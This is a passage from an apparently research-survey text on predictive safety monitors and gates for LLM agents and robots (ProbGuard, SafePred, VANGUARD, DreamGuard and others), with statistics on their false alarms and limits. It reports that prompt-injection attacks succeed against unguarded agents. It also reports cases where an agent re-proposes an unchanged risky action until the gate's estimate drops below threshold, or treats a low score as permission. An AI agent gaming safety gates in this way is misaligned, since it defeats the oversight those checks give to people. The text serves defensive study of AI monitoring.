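ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first released in 2025 as Pro2Guard and revised in 2026, builds its states from yes-or-no conditions that an expert chooses. The three conditions for the stove rule are that the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for at least the permitted time. Each combination of answers is one state, so $n$ conditions give $2^n$ states, minus any that are impossible.

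The gate uses the chance of staying safe instead of the chance of a violation. It intervenes when

$$\Pr[\text{never reach an unsafe state} \mid s] < \theta,$$

where $s$ is the present state and $\theta$ the threshold. A higher threshold therefore makes the monitor stricter. In one example the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chain puts its chance of staying safe at 86%, the threshold is 90%, and ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt.

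With these three conditions, however, the chain's state doesn't show how long the robot has been away. When the robot has been on the porch for one minute, the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and the ten minutes aren't up. All of this is still true after nine minutes, so the forecast is the same. A current-state check has the same weakness, which forecasting was supposed to remove.

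Wang and colleagues solve the problem for traffic rules by adding a countdown to the state. One rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. The monitor tracks the time left in tenths of a second as part of the state, so the forecast can change as the deadline approaches. A countdown would also work for the stove, but it would add many more states.

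### Lead times and false alarms in driving

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. They simulated seven scenarios that led to a violation and measured the average lead time at three thresholds. They then ran the monitor on safe drives to count false alarms.

| Scenario and rule | Lead time at 0.3 | Lead time at 0.5 | Lead time at 0.7 |
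|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Avoid collisions | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Avoid collisions | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
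| **Safe drives flagged** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest lead time, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold at which the monitor flagged every safe drive. An alarm that always goes off can be set to go off arbitrarily early, so the right-hand column doesn't measure how well the monitor predicts.

The column for 0.3 includes some long warnings, up to 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios the average was under a second. In scenario 4 the average was 0.01 seconds, while calculating the forecast took about 0.1 seconds, so the violation would typically have happened before the warning was ready. Wang and colleagues don't say how many safe drives they used. Even with 20, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

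The ProbGuard paper also compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At the 0.3 threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two, and later in three. The paper gives no false positive rate for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

### Stopping an agent or warning it

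The household tests used a simulated robot that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues tried two responses to a predicted violation: stopping the task, or re-prompting the robot with a description of the danger so that it would plan again.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcome | Task completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
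| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

At the strictest setting, stopping cut unsafe outcomes by 94%, but it left 87% of tasks neither unsafe nor complete. Stopping 87% of tasks at random would have left about 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% complete. ProbGuard did only slightly better, with 2.6% unsafe and 10.4% complete. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard left 5.2% unsafe and 20.3% complete, while stopping the same share of tasks at random would have left 10.4% unsafe and 15.1% complete. The forecasts help somewhat in identifying dangerous tasks, but most of the reduction in unsafe outcomes at these settings comes from stopping so many tasks.

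Re-prompting worked much better than stopping the robot. It cut unsafe outcomes by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, because a robot that receives a needless warning can carry on. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the forecast. At the same threshold, the stopping version halted most tasks, so the re-prompting version must have issued warnings in most tasks too. Reminding the robot of the safety rule at the start of every task might have worked nearly as well, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

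### How many runs a chain needs

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They also describe a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a chain's estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true probability, but it requires many more runs. The driving chains need between 185 and 1,016. The household chains need between 530 and 100,000, under a stronger guarantee that covers many safety properties at once.

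The figure of 185 is what the standard formula gives for estimating a single probability by counting:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error (0.1) and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it (0.05). Working backwards, 30 runs guarantee an error of no more than about 25 percentage points. A true 60% chance of staying safe could then come out anywhere from 35% to 85%, which covers two of the three driving thresholds. The guarantee assumes the worst case, so typical errors will be smaller, and Wang and colleagues present the 30-run tests as a trial of usefulness rather than a certification.

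Some chains need far more data because small errors in one-step probabilities can grow into large errors in the final estimate. A car in the driving simulation stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps. If its chance of a violation is 1 in 100,000 per step and its chance of finishing safely is the same, it will end in a violation half the time. If the chance of a violation is really 2 in 100,000 per step, that rises to two thirds. Thirty runs are too few to measure such a small difference in the per-step chance.

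Moves that never appeared in the data raise a further difficulty, because a count of zero would make them impossible. The usual remedy, which ProbGuard applies to the household chains, is to add one to the count of every permitted move:

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of observed moves from $i$ to $j$, $n_i$ the number of all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ the number of states that can follow $i$. With little data, the added count can dominate. If the robot was in a state ten times and four states can follow it, a move that nobody has ever seen gets a probability of 1/14, or 7%. At a threshold of 0.9, the total permitted risk is 10%. This may be one reason the strictest monitor stopped so many tasks.

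More runs can't correct badly chosen states. A stove chain without a countdown would treat the first minute and the ninth alike, even if it were estimated from a million runs. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

Choosing good states takes domain knowledge. Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard for five public collections of agent runs that had no expert-made conditions, and used the agent's latest type of action as the state. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one; random guessing would score 50%. ProbGuard scored between 53% and 72%, even with the best of 20 settings for each collection. Their own method, which also sorts runs by the latest action but trains a classifier on added details such as message lengths and error rates, scored between 70% and 94%. The failures were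 failures to complete a task, not safety violations, and the team was testing a rival to its own method. Still, the results suggest that ProbGuard depends heavily on its hand-made conditions.

### Does the present class say enough about the past?

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard both assume that, given a run's current class, its earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. SafetyDrift's own figures contradict this for the pooled chain. An agent at MILD has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps on a communication task, but less than 5% on a system administration task. Fitting a separate chain for each category corrects for that difference, but others may remain within a category.

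Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the assumption by predicting the next level from the last one, two or three levels. Accuracy was 75.3% with one level, 81.6% with two and 83.6% with three, and a statistical test rejected the one-level model. The 75.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the most likely next level in the pooled table is always the present one. A model that uses this table would therefore predict no change every time.

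They kept the simpler model because a monitor with two levels of memory had the same detection and false positive rates. But a rule that uses only the task category and ignores the agent's path also has those rates, so the test may have been unable to show any benefit from memory.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports an experiment on 15 sets of simulated runs in which the next state depended on the last two. The chain being tested assumed that it depended only on the current state. A test that compared only the timing of successes accepted the chain for all 15 sets, but a test of whether a second state of memory improved the fit rejected it for all of them. A monitor's designers should therefore run the second kind of test even if the chain predicts the timing of outcomes well. The paper's experiments all use simulated runs, so they don't show how often real agents would pass either test.

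For some agents, the last few actions may be enough to predict the next one. Cho and colleagues measured the uncertainty about a coding agent's next action in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the previous action, 0.80 given the last two, and 0.79 given the last three. Predicting the outcome of the run is a different problem, because an agent that misread a file at step 3 may make the same sequence of searches and edits as one that read it correctly.

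### Measuring a point of no return by restarting the agent

A point of no return in SafetyDrift is a property of a class, estimated from how other runs ended. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured it for individual runs. They took coding agents that had failed to fix a software bug, rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates

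$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t, \text{ steps remaining}],$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened up to step $t$. The point of no return is the earliest step from which this chance stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. If none of 24 continuations succeeds, for example, the upper limit on the chance is about 10%, which is low enough.

They found such a point in all 47 failed runs they studied with their main agent. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did, although nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came no later than the agent's first edit, and the point of no return typically came six steps after the drop. In 30 runs, though, the chance of success declined over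 several steps with no single large drop.

Language models that read the transcripts were poor at finding these moments. Four models gave 188 answers about where the failed runs first went wrong, and only 7 named the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. About two thirds of the chosen steps that were tested showed no drop at all. A monitor trained on such labels would probably learn to recognise visible mistakes, which often come too late or make no difference.

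The method measures failure at a task, and nobody has yet used it to measure safety violations in this way. In principle it would transfer directly. Evaluators could restart the customer-feedback agent from the point where it has read the emails, and count how many continuations leak them. That would show whether reading the emails made a leak likely in this particular run, which SafetyDrift's categories can't show. Evaluators would need a sandbox in which leaks are harmless, and a better way to detect leaks than checking which tool the agent called.

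The method also takes a lot of computation, about 331 continuations for each failed run. Roughly a quarter of the runs could not be rebuilt exactly because their programs printed different values each time. These limits make the method more suitable for checking a monitor before deployment than for use while an agent is working.

Even a measured point of no return applies only to an agent that continues on its own with its remaining steps. Of the continuations, 31% failed by running out of steps, and some of those might have succeeded with more. Restarting the agent can also help. When Shen and colleagues restarted 30 of the failed runs from the beginning at a moment chosen from the measurements, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agents had continued. An operator can also restart an agent that is heading towards a data leak, provided that it hasn't yet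 sent anything.

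## Using language models to predict the consequences of an action

SafetyDrift classifies an external email as a violation without examining its content, and ProbGuard reacts only to conditions an expert chose in advance. A language model can take the email's content into account and use general knowledge to predict the effects of actions that don't appear in any recorded run.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that operates a computer and has to get a software project running. The project needs a different version of the programming language Python, so the agent proposes to change the version that the whole computer uses. The project would then run, but other programs that rely on the old version would break, including the ones that install software, and the repair could mean reinstalling the operating system. A check that considered only the action,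 and not its consequences, would probably approve it as a routine upgrade.

A guard that predicts consequences works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action but doesn't carry it out yet.
2. A world model, which predicts what a proposed action will do to its environment, generates a description of the likely consequences. It is often a language model itself.
3. The world model or a separate judge lists the safety rules that those consequences would break.
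4. A gate admits the action or returns it to the agent with a reason, and the agent proposes another.

### SafePred

In SafePred, the world model receives the current screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the world model writes advice, and the agent revises its action and its plan.

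The long-term prediction is a general statement. Chen and colleagues avoided step-by-step simulation because screens change and attackers can insert text at any stage, so a simulated run can soon differ from the real one.

They tested the guard with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used the 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a test set of desktop tasks, that cover either misbehaviour by the agent itself or *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in the agent's surroundings to hijack it. They also used WASP, a set of 84 web tasks that all involve prompt injection. HarmonyGuard, the main rival, also ran on Qwen3-Max but judged only the present situation.

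| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large, and guards don't usually raise task completion as well as safety. But the results are weak evidence for long-term forecasting. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. They class 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. SafePred raised this to 44. The general safety instructions did too, but with them the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks.

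The paper reports that SafePred completed 35.0% of these 44 tasks, but that is its rate for all 100 tasks. The paper's other results imply that it completed 11 of the 44 (25.0%), compared with 10 without a guard. When Chen and colleagues removed only the long-term prediction, the agent followed the rules in 41 tasks and completed 10. In this test, long-term prediction therefore added three compliant runs and one completed task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing test sets focus on immediate violations and rarely include delayed harm.

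The guard increased usage from about 133,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task to 248,000 and made tasks take about three times as long. HarmonyGuard was just as slow.

### Guards trained to forecast

SafePred's main results come from prompting a general-purpose model. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model, VANGUARD, for the job. VANGUARD first summarizes what the agent will probably do next. It then uses this summary and the run so far to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and only the last label blocks the agent.

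During training, each summary earned a reward of

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim} + \lambda\,u,$$

where Sim measures how well the summary matched what happened next in the recorded run, $u$ is the average score of the safety judgments that used the summary, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. Both parts are needed. A summary can match the future in most details and omit the one that matters for safety, while a summary rewarded only for producing the right label need not be true. Training on either part alone gave worse results.

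Across four test sets, an average of 39.7% of attacks or unsafe episodes succeeded with no guard, and 7.1% succeeded with VANGUARD. Xiong and colleagues compare this with an average of 23.0% for six other defences, some of which barely worked. The best of the six was Qwen3-8B, the model from which VANGUARD was trained, with an average of 16.0%. The fall from 16.0% to 7.1% is therefore a better measure of what the training added.

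Much of that improvement came from a test of long computer plans, where the rate fell from 32.3% to 7.5%. The team measured how often the agent completed harmless tasks only on a different test set, where it completed 68.0% with or without VANGUARD. VANGUARD could therefore have blocked many harmless plans in the long-plan test without affecting the reported results.

The team also tested whether the forecasts themselves helped, using three of the test sets:

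| Version of the guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| VANGUARD | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Same model, no summary before judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Given a summary of the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that the content of a forecast can matter. Removing the summary from a model trained to use one handicaps it, but the version trained without forecasting did even worse. The team trained and evaluated each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The last row also suggests a limit on what better forecasting could achieve, since more than two thirds of the remaining attacks would still succeed even with perfect forecasts.

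Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, avoid generating text. Their world model is a small neural network that updates a fixed-size numerical record of the run after every step, so a check late in a long run costs no more than an early one. From its prediction of the next record, it computes one score for whether the proposed action is itself hazardous and another for whether the run is heading towards a hazard. To train the second score, they gave the steps before a hazard a target of

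$$y_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1}{\rho}\right),$$

where $t_{\text{haz}}$ is the step of the first hazardous action and $\rho$ controls how fast the target fades. If $\rho$ is 3, the targets for the four steps before the hazard, counting backwards, are 1, 0.72, 0.51 and 0.37.

A DreamGuard check takes 25 milliseconds on average. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. In a test on live agents, it reached a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility, the best trade-off among the guards compared. But its scores don't describe the danger, so an agent has less information when it revises its action.

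### Sampling possible futures

The predictive monitor that Alamdari and colleagues propose instead samples continuations of the run from the agent's own model. In slightly shortened notation, it estimates

$$\hat f^{\,k}_{\pi}(h) = \Pr\big[(f(h), f(h_{+1}), \dots, f(h_{+k})) \in \pi\big].$$

Here $h$ is the run so far, $h_{+j}$ is the run after $j$ more steps, and $k$ is the forecast horizon. The function $f$ gives the basic monitor's verdict on a run. The set $\pi$ contains the sequences of verdicts to watch for, such as every sequence that includes a violation. The estimate is the share of sampled continuations whose sequence of verdicts is in $\pi$. If the agent ships a product before payment in 6 of 20 continuations, the estimated risk is 30%.

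SafePred uses a language model both to predict what will happen and to judge the prediction. In the design described here, the language model generates the continuations and can label the events in them, but an ordinary program applies the rule. Results from Alamdari and colleagues give a good reason for this division. They gave language models long records and a simple rule about the order of two events, and the smaller models began to fail once the events were about ten steps apart. Larger models handled the simple rule but did worse on a more complex one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

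Sampling often misses rare events. If the true risk is 1%, ten continuations will contain no violation about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 299 continuations. After the first step, the continuations contain the agent's outputs but no new replies from the environment, so they can't include a malicious instruction on a web page that the agent hasn't opened.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the monitor in three text-based simulations: truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments. It predicted three steps ahead. When the predicted risk was too high, it chose the best of five alternative outputs, added a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or switched to a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these responses reduced violations with no significant loss of task performance, but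 a designer would have to know in advance which one to choose. As with ProbGuard's re-prompting, the paper reports no results for giving the reminder at every step without a forecast, so we don't know how much the forecast itself helped.

### Advisory and binding predictions

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions cause the improvements. They ran the same agents in three settings. In the first, the agent had no world model. In the advisory setting, it could consult a world model but didn't have to follow its prediction. In the binding setting, a gate checked each eligible action against the world model's prediction, returned risky actions for revision, and checked the revised versions too. The agent and the world model normally ran on the same language model.

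One test environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital work such as filing reports under rules about access and disclosure. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher safety score means fewer or less serious violations.

| Agent's model | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
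| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding predictions raised the safety scores of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. The smallest gain may be noise, since the Qwen agent scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three baselines without predictions. Completion fell clearly for two agents and hardly changed for the other two. Advisory predictions had no consistent effect.

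The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. In this table, "safe" means the percentage of runs in which the checks confirmed that the agent completed the task safely.

| Agent's model | Safe: none | Safe: advisory | Safe: binding | Completed: none | Completed: advisory | Completed: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
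| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

Here binding predictions helped the Gemini agent, seemed to hurt another and made little difference to the other two. These figures are noisy, since the GPT agent's safe completions were 5.5 points lower in the advisory setting than in the setting without a world model, even though it never consulted the model. Most of the other differences are no larger than that. The Gemini agent's gain should also be read with some caution, because its two figures may cover different sets of tasks. Its percentages fit 32 safe completions in 157 scored runs without predictions and 31 in 94 with binding ones.

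Binding predictions used 6.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on the digital tasks (about 850,000 per task, compared with 135,000) and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. The extra tokens come from the world model's calls, the history and rules repeated in each call, and the agent's revisions.

The world model's advice had little effect, partly because agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital runs and at most 16% of household runs. After about nine in ten consultations on the digital tasks, the agent's next proposal differed from the one it had asked about, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe never exceeded 20%. Zhao and colleagues also found agents treating a low risk score as permission to act. One agent asked about filing a compliance report it had drafted. The world model found no personal data in the report and returned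 a risk of zero, and the agent filed it. The evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case, which the world model had not predicted.

A binding gate can fail in a similar way. In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. Although nothing had changed, the world model now predicted that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable and put the risk at 0.45. This was below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. A gate that checks each proposal from scratch gives the agent repeated chances to get a risk estimate below the threshold.

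### Loss of recall at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately from the agents. Seven models read the beginning of recorded runs and predicted whether a particular action would be risky. Horizon 1 was the action the agent had just proposed, horizon 2 was the action after it, and so on, up to horizon 6 for digital tasks and horizon 3 for household tasks.

For several models, *risk recall*, the share of risky actions that the model flagged, dropped sharply after horizon 1, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. This can happen because most actions are safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are risky. At horizon 1, a model flags 70 of them and 40 safe actions, so its accuracy is 93%. At horizon 6, it flags 30 risky actions and 5 safe ones. Its accuracy is still 92.5%, but its recall has fallen from 70% to 30%.

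The models also became worse at naming the rule that an action would break. However, some curves recovered at later horizons, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall on digital tasks when it judged the later action directly.

Part of the decline may be unavoidable, because the answer key comes from one recorded continuation and the same agent could have acted differently from the same point. A world model that correctly estimated a 30% chance of a risky sixth action would have to answer "no", and would be marked wrong whenever the sixth action was risky. Still, a gate has to work with the same uncertainty. The models did best at horizon 1, which requires little forecasting because they are given the proposed action.

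Although VANGUARD is a guard trained to forecast, it misses many attacks when it has only early evidence. When Xiong and colleagues gave it only the first quarter of each run, 28.0% of attacks succeeded. The figure fell to 17.5% with half of the run, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it.

### Irrelevant and inverted predictions

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues tampered with them in the binding setting. They also tried replacing each prediction with the real result of running the proposed action in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment. The Qwen agent's scores on the digital tasks were:

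| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The team replaced the explanation and advice with irrelevant text and removed the numerical score, but kept the gate's original verdict on whether the action was risky. The safety gain therefore didn't depend on the explanation, but it may have depended on the verdict, so the test doesn't show that predictions are worthless. The explanation did help the agent finish its work, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it. The GLM agent showed the same pattern, while the Gemini agent became both less safe and less productive.

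Inverting the predictions did change the gate's verdicts. It blocked actions the model had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Safety rose to 90.1 because most actions are harmless, and an agent that can't take them rarely gets far enough to do damage. With inverted predictions, the Gemini agent scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. A high safety score alone therefore doesn't show whether the predictions are good or the gate is just obstructing the agent.

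Some of a normal gate's benefit may also come from obstruction, but a rough calculation suggests that more of it comes from selectively blocking dangerous actions. Assume that an agent that does nothing scores 100 for safety and 0 for completion. Cancelling a random tenth of the GLM agent's digital tasks would then lower its completion from 85.7 to 77.1 and raise its safety from 64.4 to 68.0. The binding gate lowered completion to about the same level, 77.3, but raised safety to 74.5. The Qwen agent gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of completion, a much larger gain than random cancelling would achieve for the same loss.

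The sandbox results show how much safety could improve if the consequences of a single action were predicted more accurately. Using the real result instead of the predicted one did not improve safety for the Qwen and GLM agents, but it raised the Gemini agent's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. All three agents still committed violations. A sandbox test of one action can't show what the agent will do afterwards, and it detects only the violations that its checks cover.

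### Whether the results conflict

SafePred, VANGUARD and DreamGuard all report that their guards make agents safer. Despite their paper's critical title, Zhao and colleagues found that binding predictions also made agents safer in digital tasks. Their results in household tasks were less favourable but also noisier. They used general-purpose models with a set-up based on SafePred's and did not test VANGUARD or DreamGuard, so their findings may not apply to guards trained to forecast.

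The results differ more sharply on task completion. SafePred raised completion on WASP by 34.5 points, while binding predictions never raised it noticeably in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. In WASP, planted text draws the agent away from its task, so a guard that stops the agent from following that text also helps it complete the task. SafePred also paired an older agent with a different, more recent world model, whose advice could make up for the agent's weaknesses. When the same model serves as both agent and world model, the advice is less likely to contain anything new.

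Advice may matter more than prediction in SafePred's results. When Chen and colleagues had the guards label individual steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard, which doesn't predict, 89.5%. In live runs, SafePred's completion rate was 21.4 points higher than HarmonyGuard's. The 1.1-point difference in detection is unlikely to explain that gap.

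The critical study did not test a binding gate in which the same language model saw the same history but judged only the proposed action. The safety gains on digital tasks could therefore come from a second reading of the rules rather than from predicting consequences. VANGUARD's results without its summaries are the closest substitute for that comparison, and they favour forecasting. But they come from a single training run, and nobody has repeated them with the general-purpose models that most teams would use.

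## Statistical signs that a system is close to a sudden change

A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn green with algae. Measurements taken beforehand may show almost no trend, so extrapolating from them would not predict the change. The *tipping point* is the level of fertiliser at which a small increase moves the lake into a different, lasting state. Near some tipping points, measurements fluctuate differently even though their average has barely changed. Researchers in ecology, climate science and medicine have tried to use these changes in fluctuation as a warning.

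*Critical slowing down* is usually pictured as a ball in a bowl that gets shallower as conditions worsen. After a nudge, the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom. New nudges arrive before it has recovered from the old ones, so it wanders further, and its position at one moment is more like its position a moment earlier. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) lists the usual symptoms as greater variance (the spread of readings around their average), greater autocorrelation (the correlation between each reading and an earlier one) and a longer return time after a disturbance.

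### How slow recovery raises variance

A one-line model shows where the symptoms come from:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the system's distance from its resting state at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random nudge with variance $\sigma^2$. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, $x_{t+1}$ and $x_t$ have the same variance, $V$. The nudge is independent of $x_t$, so the variances of the two terms add up:

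$$V = a^2 V + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}.$$

The correlation between neighbouring readings is $a$ itself.

| $a$ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between neighbours | Variance, if $\sigma^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 50.3 |

As $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises about fourfold, even if the nudges stay the same size. Bigger nudges would also raise the variance, but without making the system less stable or changing the correlation. A rise in both variance and correlation is therefore better evidence of lost stability than a rise in variance alone.

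In the best-studied kind of tipping point, the bottom of the bowl and its rim move together until they meet and the bowl disappears. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, use the standard approximation for the variance on the way there,

$$V \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{D}},$$

where $D$ is how far conditions still are from the tipping point and $\sigma$ is now the strength of continuous noise. The square root delays the warning. When three quarters of the distance has gone, the variance has only doubled. It reaches ten times its starting value when 99% has gone.

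These formulas relate the fluctuations to how close a system is to a tipping point, but they don't give a date for crossing it. A system can stay close for years, move away again or cross tomorrow. If $D$ shrank at a constant pace, $1/V^2$ would fall in a straight line, and an analyst could estimate the date by extending that line to zero. But the estimate would depend on the assumed pace, which the analyst can't infer from the fluctuations. A random nudge could also carry the ball over the rim before $D$ reached zero.

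### Conditions for a usable warning

The formula applies only if conditions change slowly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the nudges to be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery to be much faster than the change in conditions. Otherwise conditions shift before the system has recovered, and the readings never settle into the pattern that the formula describes. This requirement is harder to meet near the tipping point, because recovery takes longer and longer.

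These signals also do not precede every kind of tipping point. Boettiger and colleagues review a model food chain in which the top predator dies out suddenly without any earlier change in variance, and a model of hunted prey in which variance falls as collapse approaches. Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when there is no tipping point, as in a model of grazing where the prey population only declines smoothly.

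A monitor needs enough readings too, and it needs more of them the closer the system gets. If the one-line model holds, the typical error of a variance estimated from $n$ readings, as a share of the true variance, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+a^2}{1-a^2}}.$$

With 50 readings, that is 26% when $a$ is 0.5 and 62% when $a$ is 0.9. The agent runs in the SafetyDrift experiments were far too short for this calculation. Estimating autocorrelation also requires evenly spaced readings, which an agent's steps don't provide. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) points out that interpolating between uneven readings creates correlation that wasn't in the system.

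Finally, the monitor has to measure the variable that is losing stability, which is the condition Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine most closely. Suppose that each reading is the sum of two independent movements, a critical one with a variance of 1 and an unrelated, stable one with a variance of 9. When the system has covered 94% of the distance to the tipping point, the critical variance has quadrupled to 4, but the total variance has risen only from 10 to 13. An analyst who assumed that the readings measured only the critical movement would calculate from the formula that 59% of the distance remained, when the true figure was about 6%.

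If that analyst raised the alarm only when the total variance had risen by half, less than 3% of the distance would be left, compared with 44% for a pure measurement. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prove that the signal eventually appears if the readings contain any of the critical movement, but it may appear too late to act on. A flat variance is therefore poor evidence of safety, especially in a system with many interacting parts.

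### Tipping points without warning

Some jumps happen without any loss of stability. A large outside shock can throw the ball out of a deep bowl, and so can a chance series of small nudges in the same direction. In both cases $a$ stays the same until the jump begins, so there is no slowing down to detect. An agent that misreads one instruction and deletes a database is probably closer to this kind of jump than to one caused by the bowl becoming shallower.

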